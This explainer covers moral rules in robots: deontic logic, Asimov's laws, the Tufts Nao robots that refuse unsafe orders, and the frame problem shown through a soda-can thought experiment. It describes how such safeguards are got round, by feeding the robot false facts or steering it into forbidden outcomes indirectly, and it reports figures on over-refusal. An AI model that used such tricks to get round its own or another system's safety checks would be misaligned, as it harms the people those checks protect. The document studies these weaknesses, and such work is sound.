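# Simple moral rules in robots: forbidding collisions and harm, and where such rules fail

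## What it means to give a robot a moral rule

A moral rule for a robot is a principle about what the robot must, may or must not do, in a form that software can apply automatically. One candidate is "Do not drive into an obstacle", and a much harder one is "Do not let a person come to harm". Machine ethics, the small field that studies such rules, has two halves: philosophers ask whether a machine could behave ethically and whose ethics it should follow, and engineers try to build such a machine (Winfield, Michael and colleagues, *Machine Ethics*, 2019). *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) traces the field's name to a 1987 magazine article by Mitchell Waldrop.

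### From a sensor reading to a movement

Suppose a small wheeled robot has to reach a charging station at the far end of a corridor, but a box is in the way. The only rule in its software is not to drive into an obstacle.

The rule never touches the box itself. A distance sensor on the front of the robot returns a number, say 0.4 metres. A few lines of code compare that number with a threshold that the programmer chose, say 0.5 metres, and because 0.4 is smaller they set ObstacleAhead to "true". ObstacleAhead is a predicate, a statement that the software treats as true or false. Now the rule can apply:

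ObstacleAhead → Forbidden(forward)

The arrow means "if ... then". The software infers from the rule and the predicate that driving forward is forbidden. The robot has four possible actions (forward, left, right, stop), and the software removes "forward" from the list. A planner then picks the remaining action that best serves the trip to the charging station, and the motors carry it out.

Each of these steps can fail even when the others work. If an optical sensor doesn't detect a glass door, the predicate stays false and a correct rule never applies. A threshold of half a metre is too short for a robot that needs a metre to brake. And if the left turn leads to a staircase, the rule prevents a collision but still allows a more dangerous fall.

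Working systems have the same structure. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes a robot by Shim and Arkin that monitors conversations between patients and their carers. Its software turns what the robot perceives into logical assertions, and the robot intervenes when these match a rule, such as one for when the patient is yelling.

Reaching the charging station is a goal the robot pursues, while not hitting the box is a constraint, which only rules out actions. A component that checks proposed actions against such constraints and blocks those that violate them is called a governor. Nallur points out that a constraint offers certainty, because if the software can satisfy it, the robot will never reach the forbidden state. A robot whose software only penalizes collisions may still collide when the reward is large enough. But a constraint alone doesn't make a robot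 do anything, since a robot that is never switched on also satisfies "do not drive into an obstacle."

### Must, may and must not

The word "forbidden" in the corridor rule belongs to a family of three, and one operator is enough to define them all. Write Ought(p) for "it ought to be that p", and ¬ for "not". Then:

- p is obligatory when Ought(p) holds;
- p is forbidden when Ought(¬p) holds;
- p is permissible when Ought(¬p) does not hold.

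In the corridor, driving forward is forbidden. Turning left and turning right are both permissible, and neither is obligatory. If walls also block both sides, stopping is the only permissible action left, so it is obligatory.

A deontic logic is a logic with operators of this kind. The textbook version, standard deontic logic, has an axiom that carries obligations across an implication, Ought(p → q) → (Ought(p) → Ought(q)), and another that rules out contradictory obligations, Ought(p) → ¬Ought(¬p). It doesn't represent agents. "It ought to be that the corridor is clear" doesn't specify who should clear it, and a robot's software needs that information. Later logics therefore add operators for "agent *a* sees to it that p" and "agent *a* ought to see to it that p".

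Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, made such a logic the basis of a proposal: a robot should perform an action only if there is a proof, in a deontic logic that humans have selected, that the action is permissible. The burden of proof matters here. Under the corridor rule as it stands, anything goes unless the software can show that it is forbidden, so a dead sensor means a robot that drives on. Under the proposal a robot with no information has no proof either, and stays where it is. (A sensor that returns a wrong reading defeats both versions, since a proof from a false premise still goes through.)

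Bringsjord and colleagues start with an ethical code in ordinary English. The code may be utilitarian, Kantian or a mixture; they don't favour any of these. Engineers translate it into formulas, then add general truths about time and action and particular facts such as the hospital's floor plan. An automatic theorem prover draws conclusions from all of these together. If it can't reach a conclusion, the robot suspends its behaviour and humans take over the reasoning.

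Their worked example has two robots on a night shift in intensive care. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support, and could end that support to free organs for five other people. Robot R2 looks after a patient in severe pain, and could delay an expensive drug to save money. There are four candidate codes:

| Code | What the robots ought to do | Does the best outcome follow? |
|---|---|---|
| J | R1 ends life support | No |
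| J* | As J, and R2 delays the drug | No |
| O | R2 does not delay the drug | No |
| O* | As O, and R1 does not end life support | Yes |

The best outcome is the one in which both patients get their care. None of the rules in Code O is bad, but the code has no clause about life support, so the prover cannot rule out that R1 ends it. A code has to cover an act before anyone can prove that a robot will refrain from it. The proof also assumes that the robots carry out their strictest obligations. People ranked the outcomes, and the logic is used to check that a given code is enough to secure the result they wanted.

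Of the weak points Bringsjord and colleagues identified in their own work, the one that bears most on robots is how to handle what happens after somebody has broken a rule. They use a puzzle from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A surgeon, Jones, ought to operate. It ought to be that, if he operates, he tells the patient that he will. If he does not operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will. Jones does not operate. Such a case could occur in a real hospital, but standard deontic logic turns it into a contradiction. The first two statements imply that Jones ought to tell the patient, the last two imply that he ought not to, and an axiom of the logic rules out contradictory obligations. A rule about what to do once another rule has been broken is called a contrary-to-duty rule. One example, which any robot that moves among people needs, is "If you have hit someone, stop and call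 for help". Some deontic logics can handle such rules, and in 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues were still working to adapt and mechanise those logics.

### A moral rule, or only good engineering?

The philosopher James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) sets out a scale that helps to show in what sense a rule about boxes in corridors is "moral". An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Moor's examples are cash machines that must pay out the right amount and devices that warn pilots of another aircraft on a collision path. An explicit ethical agent applies general principles to different situations and resolves conflicts between them. A full ethical agent,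 such as a normal adult human, also has consciousness, intentionality and free will.

On this scale the corridor robot is an implicit ethical agent, much like the collision warning. If an engineer replaced the hard-wired check with the same rule written in a deontic logic, and used a prover to draw the inference, the robot would represent its rule and use it to select an action. That would be a step towards an explicit ethical agent, although an onlooker would see no difference in how the robot moves. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), Moor accepted that the line between implicit and explicit may sometimes be only a matter of degree.

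Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think the word "moral" does not fit such cases. Lift doors have sensors that stop them closing on people, and lawn mowers have blade guards, but nobody calls either machine moral. They argue that ethics deals with values, rights and competing ideas of a good life, and that equating it with preventing harm reduces it to safety. They also distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role in it. A therapy dog in a care home works among frail people, and its trainers make sure it is safe, but no one expects it to reason about right and wrong.

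Wendell Wallach, one of the founders of the field, remarked in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (2008) that engineers who build robots to cross a room without bumping into walls seldom aim for moral decision-making, because the basic task is hard enough. He still treated sensitivity to moral considerations as an extension of engineers' ordinary concern with safety. Winfield and colleagues go further in their reply to critics who call the existing ethical robots merely "safety plus". They argue that a passer-by who stops a distracted child from walking into a hole in the pavement keeps the child safe and also acts morally, because of the intention behind the act. They concede that robots have no intentions, but argue that a robot carries out the good intentions of its designers.

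A robot vacuum cleaner is a good test of the two positions. *LADYBIRD* (Bendel, 2017) sets out a design for one that stops for ladybirds. Its decision tree begins much like the corridor rule, by checking whether something is in the path, then whether it is an animal and how big it is. The robot stops for a ladybird because the suction could harm it, while a cat is in no such danger. Recognising the beetle takes colour sensors, a pattern detector for the spots and image recognition, since a piece of pizza can also be red with dots. Bendel attaches written reasons to the branches of the tree, some moral, some about cost or operating safety. Buyers need not share the moral reasons, and those who want a vacuum cleaner to get rid of spiders can have a different model. In 2017 the prototype was still a planned student project. Robophilosophy's *The Robot Called HAPPY HEDGEHOG* lists LADYBIRD among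 the machines later built, and presents a robot mower in the same tradition that detects hedgehogs with a thermal camera.

Sparing a ladybird does not make the owner safer or help with the cleaning, so "good engineering" does little to explain the rule. The reason for it is moral, but that reason is Bendel's, and the machine only classifies a shape and stops. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could accept that description, and Winfield and colleagues, who also locate the intention in the designer, nearly could. The disagreement is mostly about whether the robot deserves to be called moral. "Do not hit obstacles" is a moral rule in the limited sense that people have moral reasons for it, at least where the obstacle might be a person, but it does not make the robot a moral agent.

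Robots further up Moor's scale remain rare. Winfield and colleagues knew of five experimental demonstrations, all in laboratories and with very limited ethics. In a July 2025 post, *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield wrote that no ethical robots were yet in real-world use and that he expected none for some years. His claim makes sense only for robots that reason with moral rules, since implicit ethical agents are everywhere.

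### Asimov's three laws

The best-known moral rules for robots come from the short stories of Isaac Asimov. In substance they are:

1. A robot must not injure a human being, nor let one come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, as long as doing so breaks neither of the other two laws.

The ranking is part of the rules, and so is the clause on failing to act, which turns the First Law from a constraint into a standing duty to intervene. Bringsjord and colleagues sketched what that law alone would look like in logic:

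for all x, y and p: (Robot(x) ∧ Human(y)) → (Injurious(p, y) → Ought_x(¬p))

Under this formula, for any robot x, any human y and any state of affairs p that would injure y, x ought to see to it that p does not come about. Because the formula does not mention who causes p, a literal reading obliges every robot to prevent every injury to anyone. Moor concluded that household robots might therefore have to roam the world looking for people to rescue, or obstruct their owners' plans because most plans carry some risk.

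Asimov drew his plots from such problems, and researchers generally regard his laws as unsuitable for real machines. The laws are still useful in experiments because they are short, ranked and familiar. Nallur describes experiments in which Vanderelst and Winfield gave a humanoid robot goals that conflicted with the laws. Winfield's earlier robots, which block a person's path to prevent a fall, follow a version of the First Law.

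### Where the rule comes from

In a top-down approach, such as Asimov's laws, somebody states a rule or a theory and engineers design the robot's control software around it. In a bottom-up approach, the system has no written rule and learns from experience which behaviour earns a reward. These definitions come from Wallach's *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009); Winfield swaps the two labels. A bottom-up corridor robot would lose points for each collision in training until it steered round boxes. No line of its program would contain the rule, so engineers could not read it, correct it or use it in a proof.

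Some programs combine stated principles with rules learned from cases. Nallur describes one that gave medical advice. It started from the principles of a standard work on biomedical ethics and derived its working rules from training cases. If a patient refused an antibiotic that could save their life, the program advised the nurse to try once more to change the patient's mind.

A top-down designer has to choose the rules in advance, and the robot will meet situations the designer did not foresee. A system that learns its principles from examples also learns any bias in them, and a principle that fits one setting may fail in another.

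### Checking the rule

Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, while validation means showing that the specification is the right one. For the corridor robot, verification would establish that the wheels never drive forward while ObstacleAhead is true. The robot could pass that check and still hit the glass door, because the door never made ObstacleAhead true. Validation has to address the door and also whether the rule is wise, since perhaps the robot ought to push through a plastic strip curtain or nudge someone out of danger.

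Bringsjord and colleagues see two ways to verify software. Engineers can run it on test cases and trust it after enough successes, or they can look for a proof that it will behave as expected. Bringsjord and colleagues prefer proof, because software can fail the next trial no matter how many it has passed. Model checking, an automatic search through every possible run of a model, falls under the second approach.

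No comparable method exists for validation. Nallur found no generally accepted test cases and no agreement on which ethics to implement, and noted that researchers mostly use stock dilemmas such as the runaway trolley that will kill either five workers or one. Moor suggested comparing a robot's decisions with human judgements, but preferred asking the robot to justify them, because people disagree so much about the decisions themselves. Susan and Michael Anderson, who work on robots for elder care, showed their system's choices to five ethicists. Winfield and colleagues report agreement of between 75% and 100%, with the most dispute over whether a carer should accept a patient's refusal of treatment. Five is a small panel, and the ethicists could agree with a decision that the machine reached for a bad reason. Arnold and Scheutz object to such tests for this second reason, and want the reasoning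 itself to be open to verification.

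## A robot that refuses to walk into an obstacle

The corridor robot deals only with a box, but a robot that takes spoken orders also deals with people, who may order it to walk into the box. Briggs and Scheutz studied this case at Tufts University in *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (2015). They programmed Naos, which are small humanoid robots, to check each order against a few rules and, if the check fails, to refuse aloud and give a reason. Naos are 23 inches tall and have cameras and sonar, according to Briggs and Scheutz's Scientific American article, *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"*.

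In the main scene, a Nao robot stands on a desk near the edge. It sits and stands when a person tells it to. Then the person tells it to walk forward, and it answers, "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead." The person repeats the order, and the robot replies, "But, it is unsafe." The person promises to catch it, and the robot says "Okay". When told again to walk forward, it walks off the edge into the person's arms.

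Two other videos use an obstacle instead of an edge. In one, described in a November 2015 UPI report (Gephardt Daily, *‘I’m Sorry, I Can’t Do That’*), a robot named Shafer stands in front of a wall of stacked objects and refuses to walk because there is an obstacle ahead. When the person explains that the obstacle is "not solid", Shafer walks forward and knocks the wall over. In the other, a person tells a robot named Dempster to disable its obstacle detection, and it answers, "You are not authorized to do that" (Armbrecht, 2015).

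### Five conditions and four checks

Briggs and Scheutz list five conditions that have to hold before a robot accepts an order:

1. Knowledge: the robot knows how to carry out the order.
2. Capacity: its body is able to do so, both now and normally.
3. Priority and timing: it can do so at this moment.
4. Social role: its role obliges it to do so.
5. Norms: the act breaks no moral or social principle.

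The idea comes from linguistics, where such requirements are called felicity conditions. Robots before 2015 could already refuse a command because they lacked the knowledge or ability to carry it out. Briggs and Scheutz wanted a single program that could also refuse because of who was asking or what the act would cause.

Their program makes four checks instead of going through the list item by item. The dialogue software first works out whether the sentence is an order. It then looks for a script to carry out the order, and if there is none, the robot says it doesn't know how. Next it tries to derive from stored facts and rules that the robot should adopt the order as a goal. If this fails, a hand-written function finds the fact that blocked the derivation and turns it into an excuse. If it succeeds, the script starts, and the software checks whether the script has failed and why. The robot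 says "Okay" only when an order passes all four checks.

### The seven rules

The third check, the derivation of a goal, contains the moral content. In the rules below, α is an agent such as the robot, β is another agent such as the person giving orders, and φ is the state of affairs the order would bring about. Obl and per stand for "obligatory" and "permissible".

Rule 1 governs when an order becomes a goal:

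obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

The robot adopts φ as a goal if it is obligated to bring φ about and not permitted to leave φ undone. In standard deontic logic these two conditions are equivalent, so the second would be redundant. Briggs and Scheutz treat them separately in their program, where obl records that someone with the right role wants φ, and per records what the safety principle allows.

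Rules 2 to 4 deal with roles:

Rule 2: oblR1(α, β, φ) ∨ ... ∨ oblRn(α, β, φ) ⇒ obl(α, φ)

Rule 3: want(β, φ) ∧ isSuperiorOf(β, α) ∧ ¬isAdminGoal(φ) ⇒ oblR1(α, β, φ)

Rule 4: want(β, φ) ∧ role(β, adminOf(α)) ∧ isAdminGoal(φ) ⇒ oblR2(α, β, φ)

Under rule 2, the robot has an obligation if at least one of its social roles creates it. Rule 3 creates an obligation when a supervisor wants something, unless only an administrator may set that goal. Rule 4 covers those restricted goals and requires the speaker to be the robot's administrator.

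Rules 5 to 7 deal with safety:

Rule 5: unsafe(φ) ⇒ ∀α: per(α, ¬φ)

Rule 6: ∃α: hasEffect(φ, possibly(harmed(α))) ⇒ unsafe(φ)

Rule 7: ahead(noSupport) ∧ ¬∃exception(hasEffect(movedOneMeter(self), possibly(harmed(self)))) ⇒ hasEffect(movedOneMeter(self), possibly(harmed(self)))

Under rule 5, every agent may leave an action φ undone if it is unsafe, and under rule 6, φ is unsafe if it could harm any agent. Rule 7 covers the one kind of harm the example needs. If there is nothing to stand on ahead and the software has no exception on record, moving one metre forward could harm the robot.

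### Two refusals at the table edge

When the person first says "Walk forward", the robot would refuse in the same words even without rules 5 to 7. The software has no stored fact about the edge that would mark the order as unsafe, so the robot adopts it as a goal. The walking script first turns on the sonar to check for hazards, and the sonar detects no support ahead. The software marks the goal as failed and stores ahead(noSupport), along with a note that this is the reason for the failure. The dialogue software uses that note to build the excuse about missing support. Like Moor's collision warning, the sonar check makes the robot an implicit ethical agent at most.

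By the time the person repeats the order, ahead(noSupport) is among the stored facts, and now the moral rule applies. Write m for movedOneMeter(self) and commX for the speaker. The derivation runs as follows:

| Line | Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | want(commX, m) | The order "Walk forward" |
| 2 | isSuperiorOf(commX, self) | Stored fact about the speaker |
| 3 | ¬isAdminGoal(m) | Walking is an ordinary goal |
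| 4 | oblR1(self, commX, m) | Lines 1 to 3 and rule 3 |
| 5 | obl(self, m) | Line 4 and rule 2 |
| 6 | ahead(noSupport) | The failed sonar check |
| 7 | No exception on record | Nobody has supplied one |
| 8 | hasEffect(m, possibly(harmed(self))) | Lines 6 and 7 and rule 7 |
| 9 | unsafe(m) | Line 8 and rule 6 |
| 10 | per(self, ¬m) | Line 9 and rule 5 |
| 11 | goal(self, m) does not follow | Line 10 blocks rule 1 |

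The software then searches for why no goal followed, proves unsafe(m), and the robot says, "But, it is unsafe." Lines 5 and 10 would contradict each other in standard deontic logic, since the robot ought to walk and may also stay where it is. Rule 1 resolves the conflict in favour of staying.

The promise "I will catch you" changes line 7. Line 8 no longer follows because an exception is now on record, and without line 8, lines 9 and 10 don't follow either. Line 5 still holds, so rule 1 now produces the goal and the robot walks.

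The sonar stopped the first attempt, and there was still no support ahead when the robot later walked off the desk. An exception to rule 7 does not change the sonar reading, so something must also have overridden the check inside the walking script. Briggs and Scheutz do not say what it was, and the step-by-step retelling in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) does not include it either.

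### The rule for an obstacle

Briggs and Scheutz printed only the table-edge rule. They mentioned a similar interaction with obstacles and linked to the video. The matching rule would presumably look like this, though the formula is a reconstruction and the name ahead(obstacle) is a guess:

ahead(obstacle) ∧ ¬∃exception(hasEffect(movedOneMeter(self), possibly(harmed(self)))) ⇒ hasEffect(movedOneMeter(self), possibly(harmed(self)))

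If there is an obstacle ahead and no exception on record, moving one metre forward could harm the robot. Rules 6, 5 and 1 then lead it to refuse, as they did at the edge.

*Strategies and Mechanisms to Enable Dialogue Agents to Respond Appropriately*, a later paper by Briggs and Scheutz, includes the Shafer dialogue. (In the transcript Shafer complains of "no support ahead", apparently left over from the desk scene; the explanation that follows has "an obstacle ahead".) Shafer answers "Okay..." before refusing, because the script starts a moment before the sonar result arrives. So this refusal, too, comes from the failed check and not from the moral rule. Briggs and Scheutz add that a speaker can get round such objections by providing new facts about the surroundings, such as "The obstacle is not solid". The robot then walks, either because the statement works as an exception, like the promise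 to catch the robot, or because the real rule has a further condition, solid(obstacle), which the statement makes false.

### Who may change the rule

Dempster can refuse this order without using any of the safety rules. If switching off obstacle detection counts as an administrator's goal, rule 3 doesn't apply, because it covers only ordinary goals, and rule 4 doesn't apply, because the speaker is not the administrator. No obligation follows, so rule 1 produces no goal, and the robot would refuse the same order even in an empty room.

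It is unclear whether anyone filmed an administrator successfully giving this order. The Next Web's *These defiant robots are learning to reject human orders* (2015) describes such a scene as the last of the three videos, but the UPI report doesn't mention it and instead describes the clip in which the speaker says the wall isn't solid.

The two obstacle videos together show that the program restricts who may change its settings but not who may supply facts, even though false information can do as much damage as a disabled sensor. A person without authority cannot switch off the obstacle check, but none of the printed rules stops that person from telling the robot that the obstacle isn't solid, and the robot then walks into it.

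In Scientific American, Briggs and Scheutz called their robot "credulous" and acknowledged that a malicious person could have tricked it into walking off the table. Their later paper contains a rule for plain statements, under which the robot infers from "The obstacle is not solid" only that the speaker wants it to believe this. A more careful robot could check the claim against its own sensors or the speaker's record before believing it, but the robot in the demonstration took the speaker's word.

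There is still a good case for letting people supply exceptions, because the person knew the wall was flimsy and the robot's sonar couldn't distinguish it from brick. Ackerman, in *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans*, explained that the robot gives its reason, such as "no support ahead", so that the person knows what information it lacks. A robot that never accepted such information would be safer from liars but much less useful to everyone else.

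### Where the rules are weak

Rule 5 permits the robot to leave an unsafe act undone, whereas a ban would require it to. The difference has no effect in the demonstration, because rule 1 turns every permission to refuse into an actual refusal. But if some other part of the software planned a walk off the table as a step towards another goal, rule 5 would not forbid it. The robot also cannot weigh the danger against a good reason to take the risk, such as reaching someone who needs help, because any derivable harm cancels the order.

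The word "possibly" in rule 6 has no threshold. Taken literally, it would make almost every order unsafe, because almost every movement could harm somebody. The robot can still act only because its software has to derive each harm from a specific rule, such as rule 7. The programmer therefore sets the threshold by choosing which harms to write down, and any harm left out doesn't count. As Ackerman observed, the robot treats an act as fine unless it has information about a danger, so the burden of proof is the same as under the corridor rule.

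Estimating the risk numerically only partly solves this problem. In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) tested simulated robots on a stream of commands, some of them risky. Under a policy of obeying every command, 70.2% of the risky commands ended in a safety violation. A policy that refused whenever the estimated risk passed a fixed threshold reduced this to 25.8%, with 10.6 refusals per episode, about 91% of them justified. A policy trained by reinforcement learning reduced it to 0.5%, but refused 19.2 times per episode, and only 78% of those refusals were justified. The study also tested a constraint that removes the option to comply when the risk is high. The violation rate was then 1.3% with the kinds of simulated user the robot had trained with, but rose to 8.3% with unfamiliar users and disturbances such as noisier risk estimates.

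Rule 6 covers only harm to an agent, and the only agent rule 7 mentions is the robot itself. A wall of stacked objects is not an agent, so the rules don't stop the robot from destroying it. Once Shafer's software accepts that the wall poses no danger to Shafer, the robot knocks it down, and it would do the same if the wall were somebody's half-finished model. A person in the robot's path is an agent, so rule 6 would cover them in principle, but someone would first have to add a rule like rule 7 for inferring that walking forward could harm a person, and the robot would need a sensor that can recognise people. As printed, the rules implement a version of Asimov's Third Law, self-protection, but not yet the First. Briggs and colleagues still argue that self-protection has a moral basis, because a robot that walks off a cliff on command destroys something its owner and teammates want to keep.

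### How little the demonstration tested

Briggs and Scheutz described the videos as proof-of-concept interactions. They reported no success rate and no trials with people from outside the laboratory. They planned to run many simulated orders and situations through the software, have online volunteers judge the answers, and let volunteers give a robot orders in person. Their separate experiment with a tower of soda cans tested how people react when a robot protests. It did not test these rules, because an operator controlled the robot.

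Scheutz acknowledged in *Why Robots Need to Be Able to Say "No"* that the programs were "still a long way" from handling his own examples. Two years after the demonstration, he wrote in *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents* (2017) that no cognitive architecture had even rudimentary moral competence. A cognitive architecture is a software framework that combines perception, language, reasoning and action, such as the one behind the Nao demonstration.

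### When a robot should refuse, and in what words

In their review, Briggs and colleagues keep the five conditions and use three invented cases to argue that roles matter as much as safety. In the first, a robot follows a stranger who tells it to come along. In the second, a care-home robot leaves the common room, where it is on duty, because one resident wants help elsewhere. In the third, a builder asks for one more plank, and the robot tears it off the neighbour's fence. All three robots are able to do what they are asked, and none faces a physical hazard. Rules 3 and 4 would stop the first robot if its software had information showing that the stranger has no authority over it. Stopping the third would require a rule about property, which is missing from the seven rules.

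The review also covers how a robot should word its refusals. In one experiment, 58 people watched videos in which a Pepper robot teaches two players the game Battleship. One player leaves the room, and the other asks the robot either to give a hint or to look for money in the absent player's wallet. The robot responds with a pointed question or an outright rebuke. Viewers found the rebuke too harsh for the hint request and liked the robot less for it. They found the question too mild for the wallet request, though the evidence for this was weaker. Briggs and colleagues concluded that, when unsure, a robot should err on the side of mildness.

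A follow-up with 118 people varied the apparent gender of the robot and of the person giving the order. After a strong refusal, male participants liked a male-presenting robot more and a female-presenting robot less. These ratings reflect the participants' prejudices as much as the quality of the wording, so a designer who tuned a robot to please them would build those prejudices into it.

Briggs and colleagues also warn against seeming to go along with a bad order. Even asking for clarification can suggest that the act is acceptable. Shafer says "Okay..." before refusing to walk into a pile of boxes, which is harmless, but the same sequence would be a poor response to an order to hurt someone.

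### Studies from 2025 and 2026

At the table edge the robot first gave a physical reason and then a safety reason. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, tested which kind people prefer when both apply. Their 97 American participants watched videos in which someone orders a Nao to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping person. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. Each participant saw three of the nine combinations and, for each, chose among four refusals:

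| Reason the robot gives | Choices out of 291 |
|---|---|
| Moral reason only | 132 |
| Moral reason and lack of ability | 126 |
| Lack of ability only | 13 |
| No reason | 20 |

Almost nine in ten choices included the moral reason, and the proportions barely changed with the contents of the cup or the difficulty of the action. A robot that only says it can't throw accurately implies that it would throw the coffee if it could. Participants split over whether the robot should also mention its ability. Some thought this weakened the moral point, and others wanted to know what the robot could do. The result is limited because participants already knew the robot's abilities before they watched, and they considered even the request with the empty cup clearly wrong. It provides little evidence about an order like "walk forward", where the only problem is the table edge.

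Kuzmenko and Shvai based part of their simulation on a survey that comes closer to that case. They gave 54 people, mostly aged 18 to 24 and living in Ukraine, ten short written scenes in which someone gives a robot a risky order, such as lifting a crate above its rated capacity. The robot obeys, refuses with concern about harm, or refuses and offers a safer alternative. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was 2.84 when the robot obeyed, 6.11 when it refused with concern and 6.20 when it offered an alternative. The difference between the two refusals is negligible. Because every order was plainly risky and every refusal came with an explanation or an offer, the survey can't show how people would judge a bare "no", or a robot that refuses a harmless order. Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2026), in *Beyond Justification*, also suggest that refusals that add something constructive may make a robot seem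 more trustworthy.

A refusal may affect trust differently when it leaves the person worse off. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), an experiment with the same main title as Kuzmenko and Shvai's paper, 38 people played a firefighting game alongside a robot that at one point refused to help them immediately. Half received an explanation. Trust fell sharply in both groups right after the refusal, so the explanation did not prevent the initial drop. By the last measurement, the average trust score had recovered to 7.89 with an explanation and 6.21 without (p = 0.026). With only 19 people in each group, the size of that difference is uncertain.

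All of these studies assume that the robot refuses, which is doubtful for robots that run on language models. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) found that models which refused 73% of users' requests in text refused at most 25% when they controlled a robot.

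## One rule about a tower of soda cans

Whether the Naos at Tufts walked or refused depended heavily on which facts their software had at that moment. Three years earlier, Briggs, one of the two researchers, had built a thought experiment around this dependence in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (2012). A robot called M1 is in a room with several towers of soda cans, each a different colour. Its software records who owns the cans of each colour. The red tower belongs to somebody who isn't there, and the others belong to the operator, the person giving the orders. M1 has one moral rule: it is unethical to knock down a tower that does not belong to your operator.

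Briggs made the rule trivial on purpose. Other researchers had been working on questions such as when a military robot may use lethal force, and their systems assumed that the answer to "is that soldier surrendering?" was already available. If such a system decides wrongly, the fault could lie in its rules or in its facts. With M1 it can only lie in the facts, because any programmer can apply the rule about cans perfectly. In the notation of the corridor rule, it would read:

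KnocksDown(a, t) ∧ ¬Owns(operator, t) → Forbidden(a)

The rule forbids any action that knocks down a tower the operator doesn't own. To apply it, the software needs facts about what the action does and who owns the tower.

### "Go straight"

When the operator says "Robot, knock down the red tower!", M1 refuses. The order is to knock the tower down, so KnocksDown is true without further reasoning, and M1 gets the other information it needs from the ownership record.

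M1 also obeys the commands "turn left", "turn right", "go backwards" and "go straight". The operator uses these to place it in front of the red tower and then says "go straight". The software contains no statement that going straight knocks anything down, so the rule doesn't apply, and M1 drives into the tower.

It is easy to add the missing inference rule:

Ahead(t) → KnocksDown(go straight, t)

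Now M1 can infer from Ahead(red) that going straight would knock down the red tower, and it refuses. Rule 7 in the Nao program does the same job when it connects a one-metre step with possible harm. (Even this small rule needs more work. As written, M1 would refuse to move ten centimetres towards a red tower at the far end of the room.)

Briggs then asks whether M1 would need any other rules, and raises two further cases. In one, a green tower hides the red one directly behind it. M1 detects a green tower ahead, and green belongs to the operator, so M1 may go straight. It drives through the green cans into the red ones. Another inference rule would not help unless the software also had a record of the red tower, either because M1 had detected it earlier or because someone had mentioned it.

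In the other case, the two towers stand side by side in full view, and the green one topples into the red one. M1 has the right facts about where everything is, but its inference rule covers only towers that the robot itself runs into. A better rule would have to account for the height of the green tower, the gap between the towers and the direction of the push, as well as the fact that loose cans don't fall as one rigid piece. *ProRAC* (Wu and Liu, 2025) gives the standard name for this difficulty, the ramification problem, in which an action has many indirect effects that nobody has written down.

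The rule has more gaps when the robot can do more. Briggs mentions moving towers, throwing objects and repainting towers. Repainting is a problem because M1 records ownership by colour. If the operator has M1 paint the red tower green, nothing falls, so the rule doesn't apply. The operator can then order M1 to knock down the green tower, which M1's record lists as the operator's. A sale causes the opposite problem. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, gives the example of selling a lamp, which changes its owner but not its appearance.

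### Dennett's three robots

Briggs compares M1 to a robot in the story that opens the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). In the story, three successive robots have to rescue a spare battery that is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb.

The first robot, R1, pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 had that fact in its memory but didn't infer that the bomb would come along with the battery.

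The designers build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. It proves that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes as it starts a proof about how often the wheels will turn. The third robot, R2D1, also sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant consequences to a list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off.

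M1 in front of the red tower is in the same position as R1. A programmer who gave M1 every inference rule that might matter would bring it closer to R1D1's position. To avoid both failures, a robot must work out which consequences of an action matter without listing or computing all of them, and the difficulty of doing this is called the frame problem.

The name comes from a narrower problem in logic. A theorem prover can't infer that the green tower is still green after M1 moves it unless somebody adds a "frame axiom" stating that moving a tower doesn't change its color. Nearly every pairing of an action with a property it doesn't change needs its own axiom, so 20 actions and 50 properties require almost 1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes this narrow version as "more-or-less solved". Logicians found ways to state, as a default, that an action changes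 nothing unless there is evidence that it does.

That default saves a lot of writing, but it doesn't help M1. Nothing in M1's original software connects "go straight" with the red tower, so the default implies that the tower will still be standing afterwards. The solution to the narrow problem takes the list of effects as given, and M1's list omitted the effect on the tower.

More knowledge doesn't remove the broader problem either. Dennett supposes that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect of its actions, including a 0.7864 probability that the wheels will make an audible noise and a 0.997 probability that the bomb will stay on the moving wagon. R1D1 still has to pick out the probability about the bomb from all the others in time.

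### How bad is it in a room full of cans?

The frame problem hardly matters in a small enough world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a simple robot can check its entire database after every action, and Dennett makes a similar point about Shakey, an early robot in a simplified environment. M1 could check all eight towers before every move.

The moral rule also narrows the search. M1's software can reason backwards from the red tower to whatever could bring it down, instead of working out everything that follows from "go straight", so it never considers irrelevant details such as the colour of the walls. R1D1 could have done something similar by starting from what might destroy the battery. But a backward search is only as good as its list of ways a tower can fall, and outside a tidy laboratory that list has no obvious end (a slammed door, a tug on the tablecloth). With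 a rule as broad as "do not let a person come to harm", the search has to consider nearly everything.

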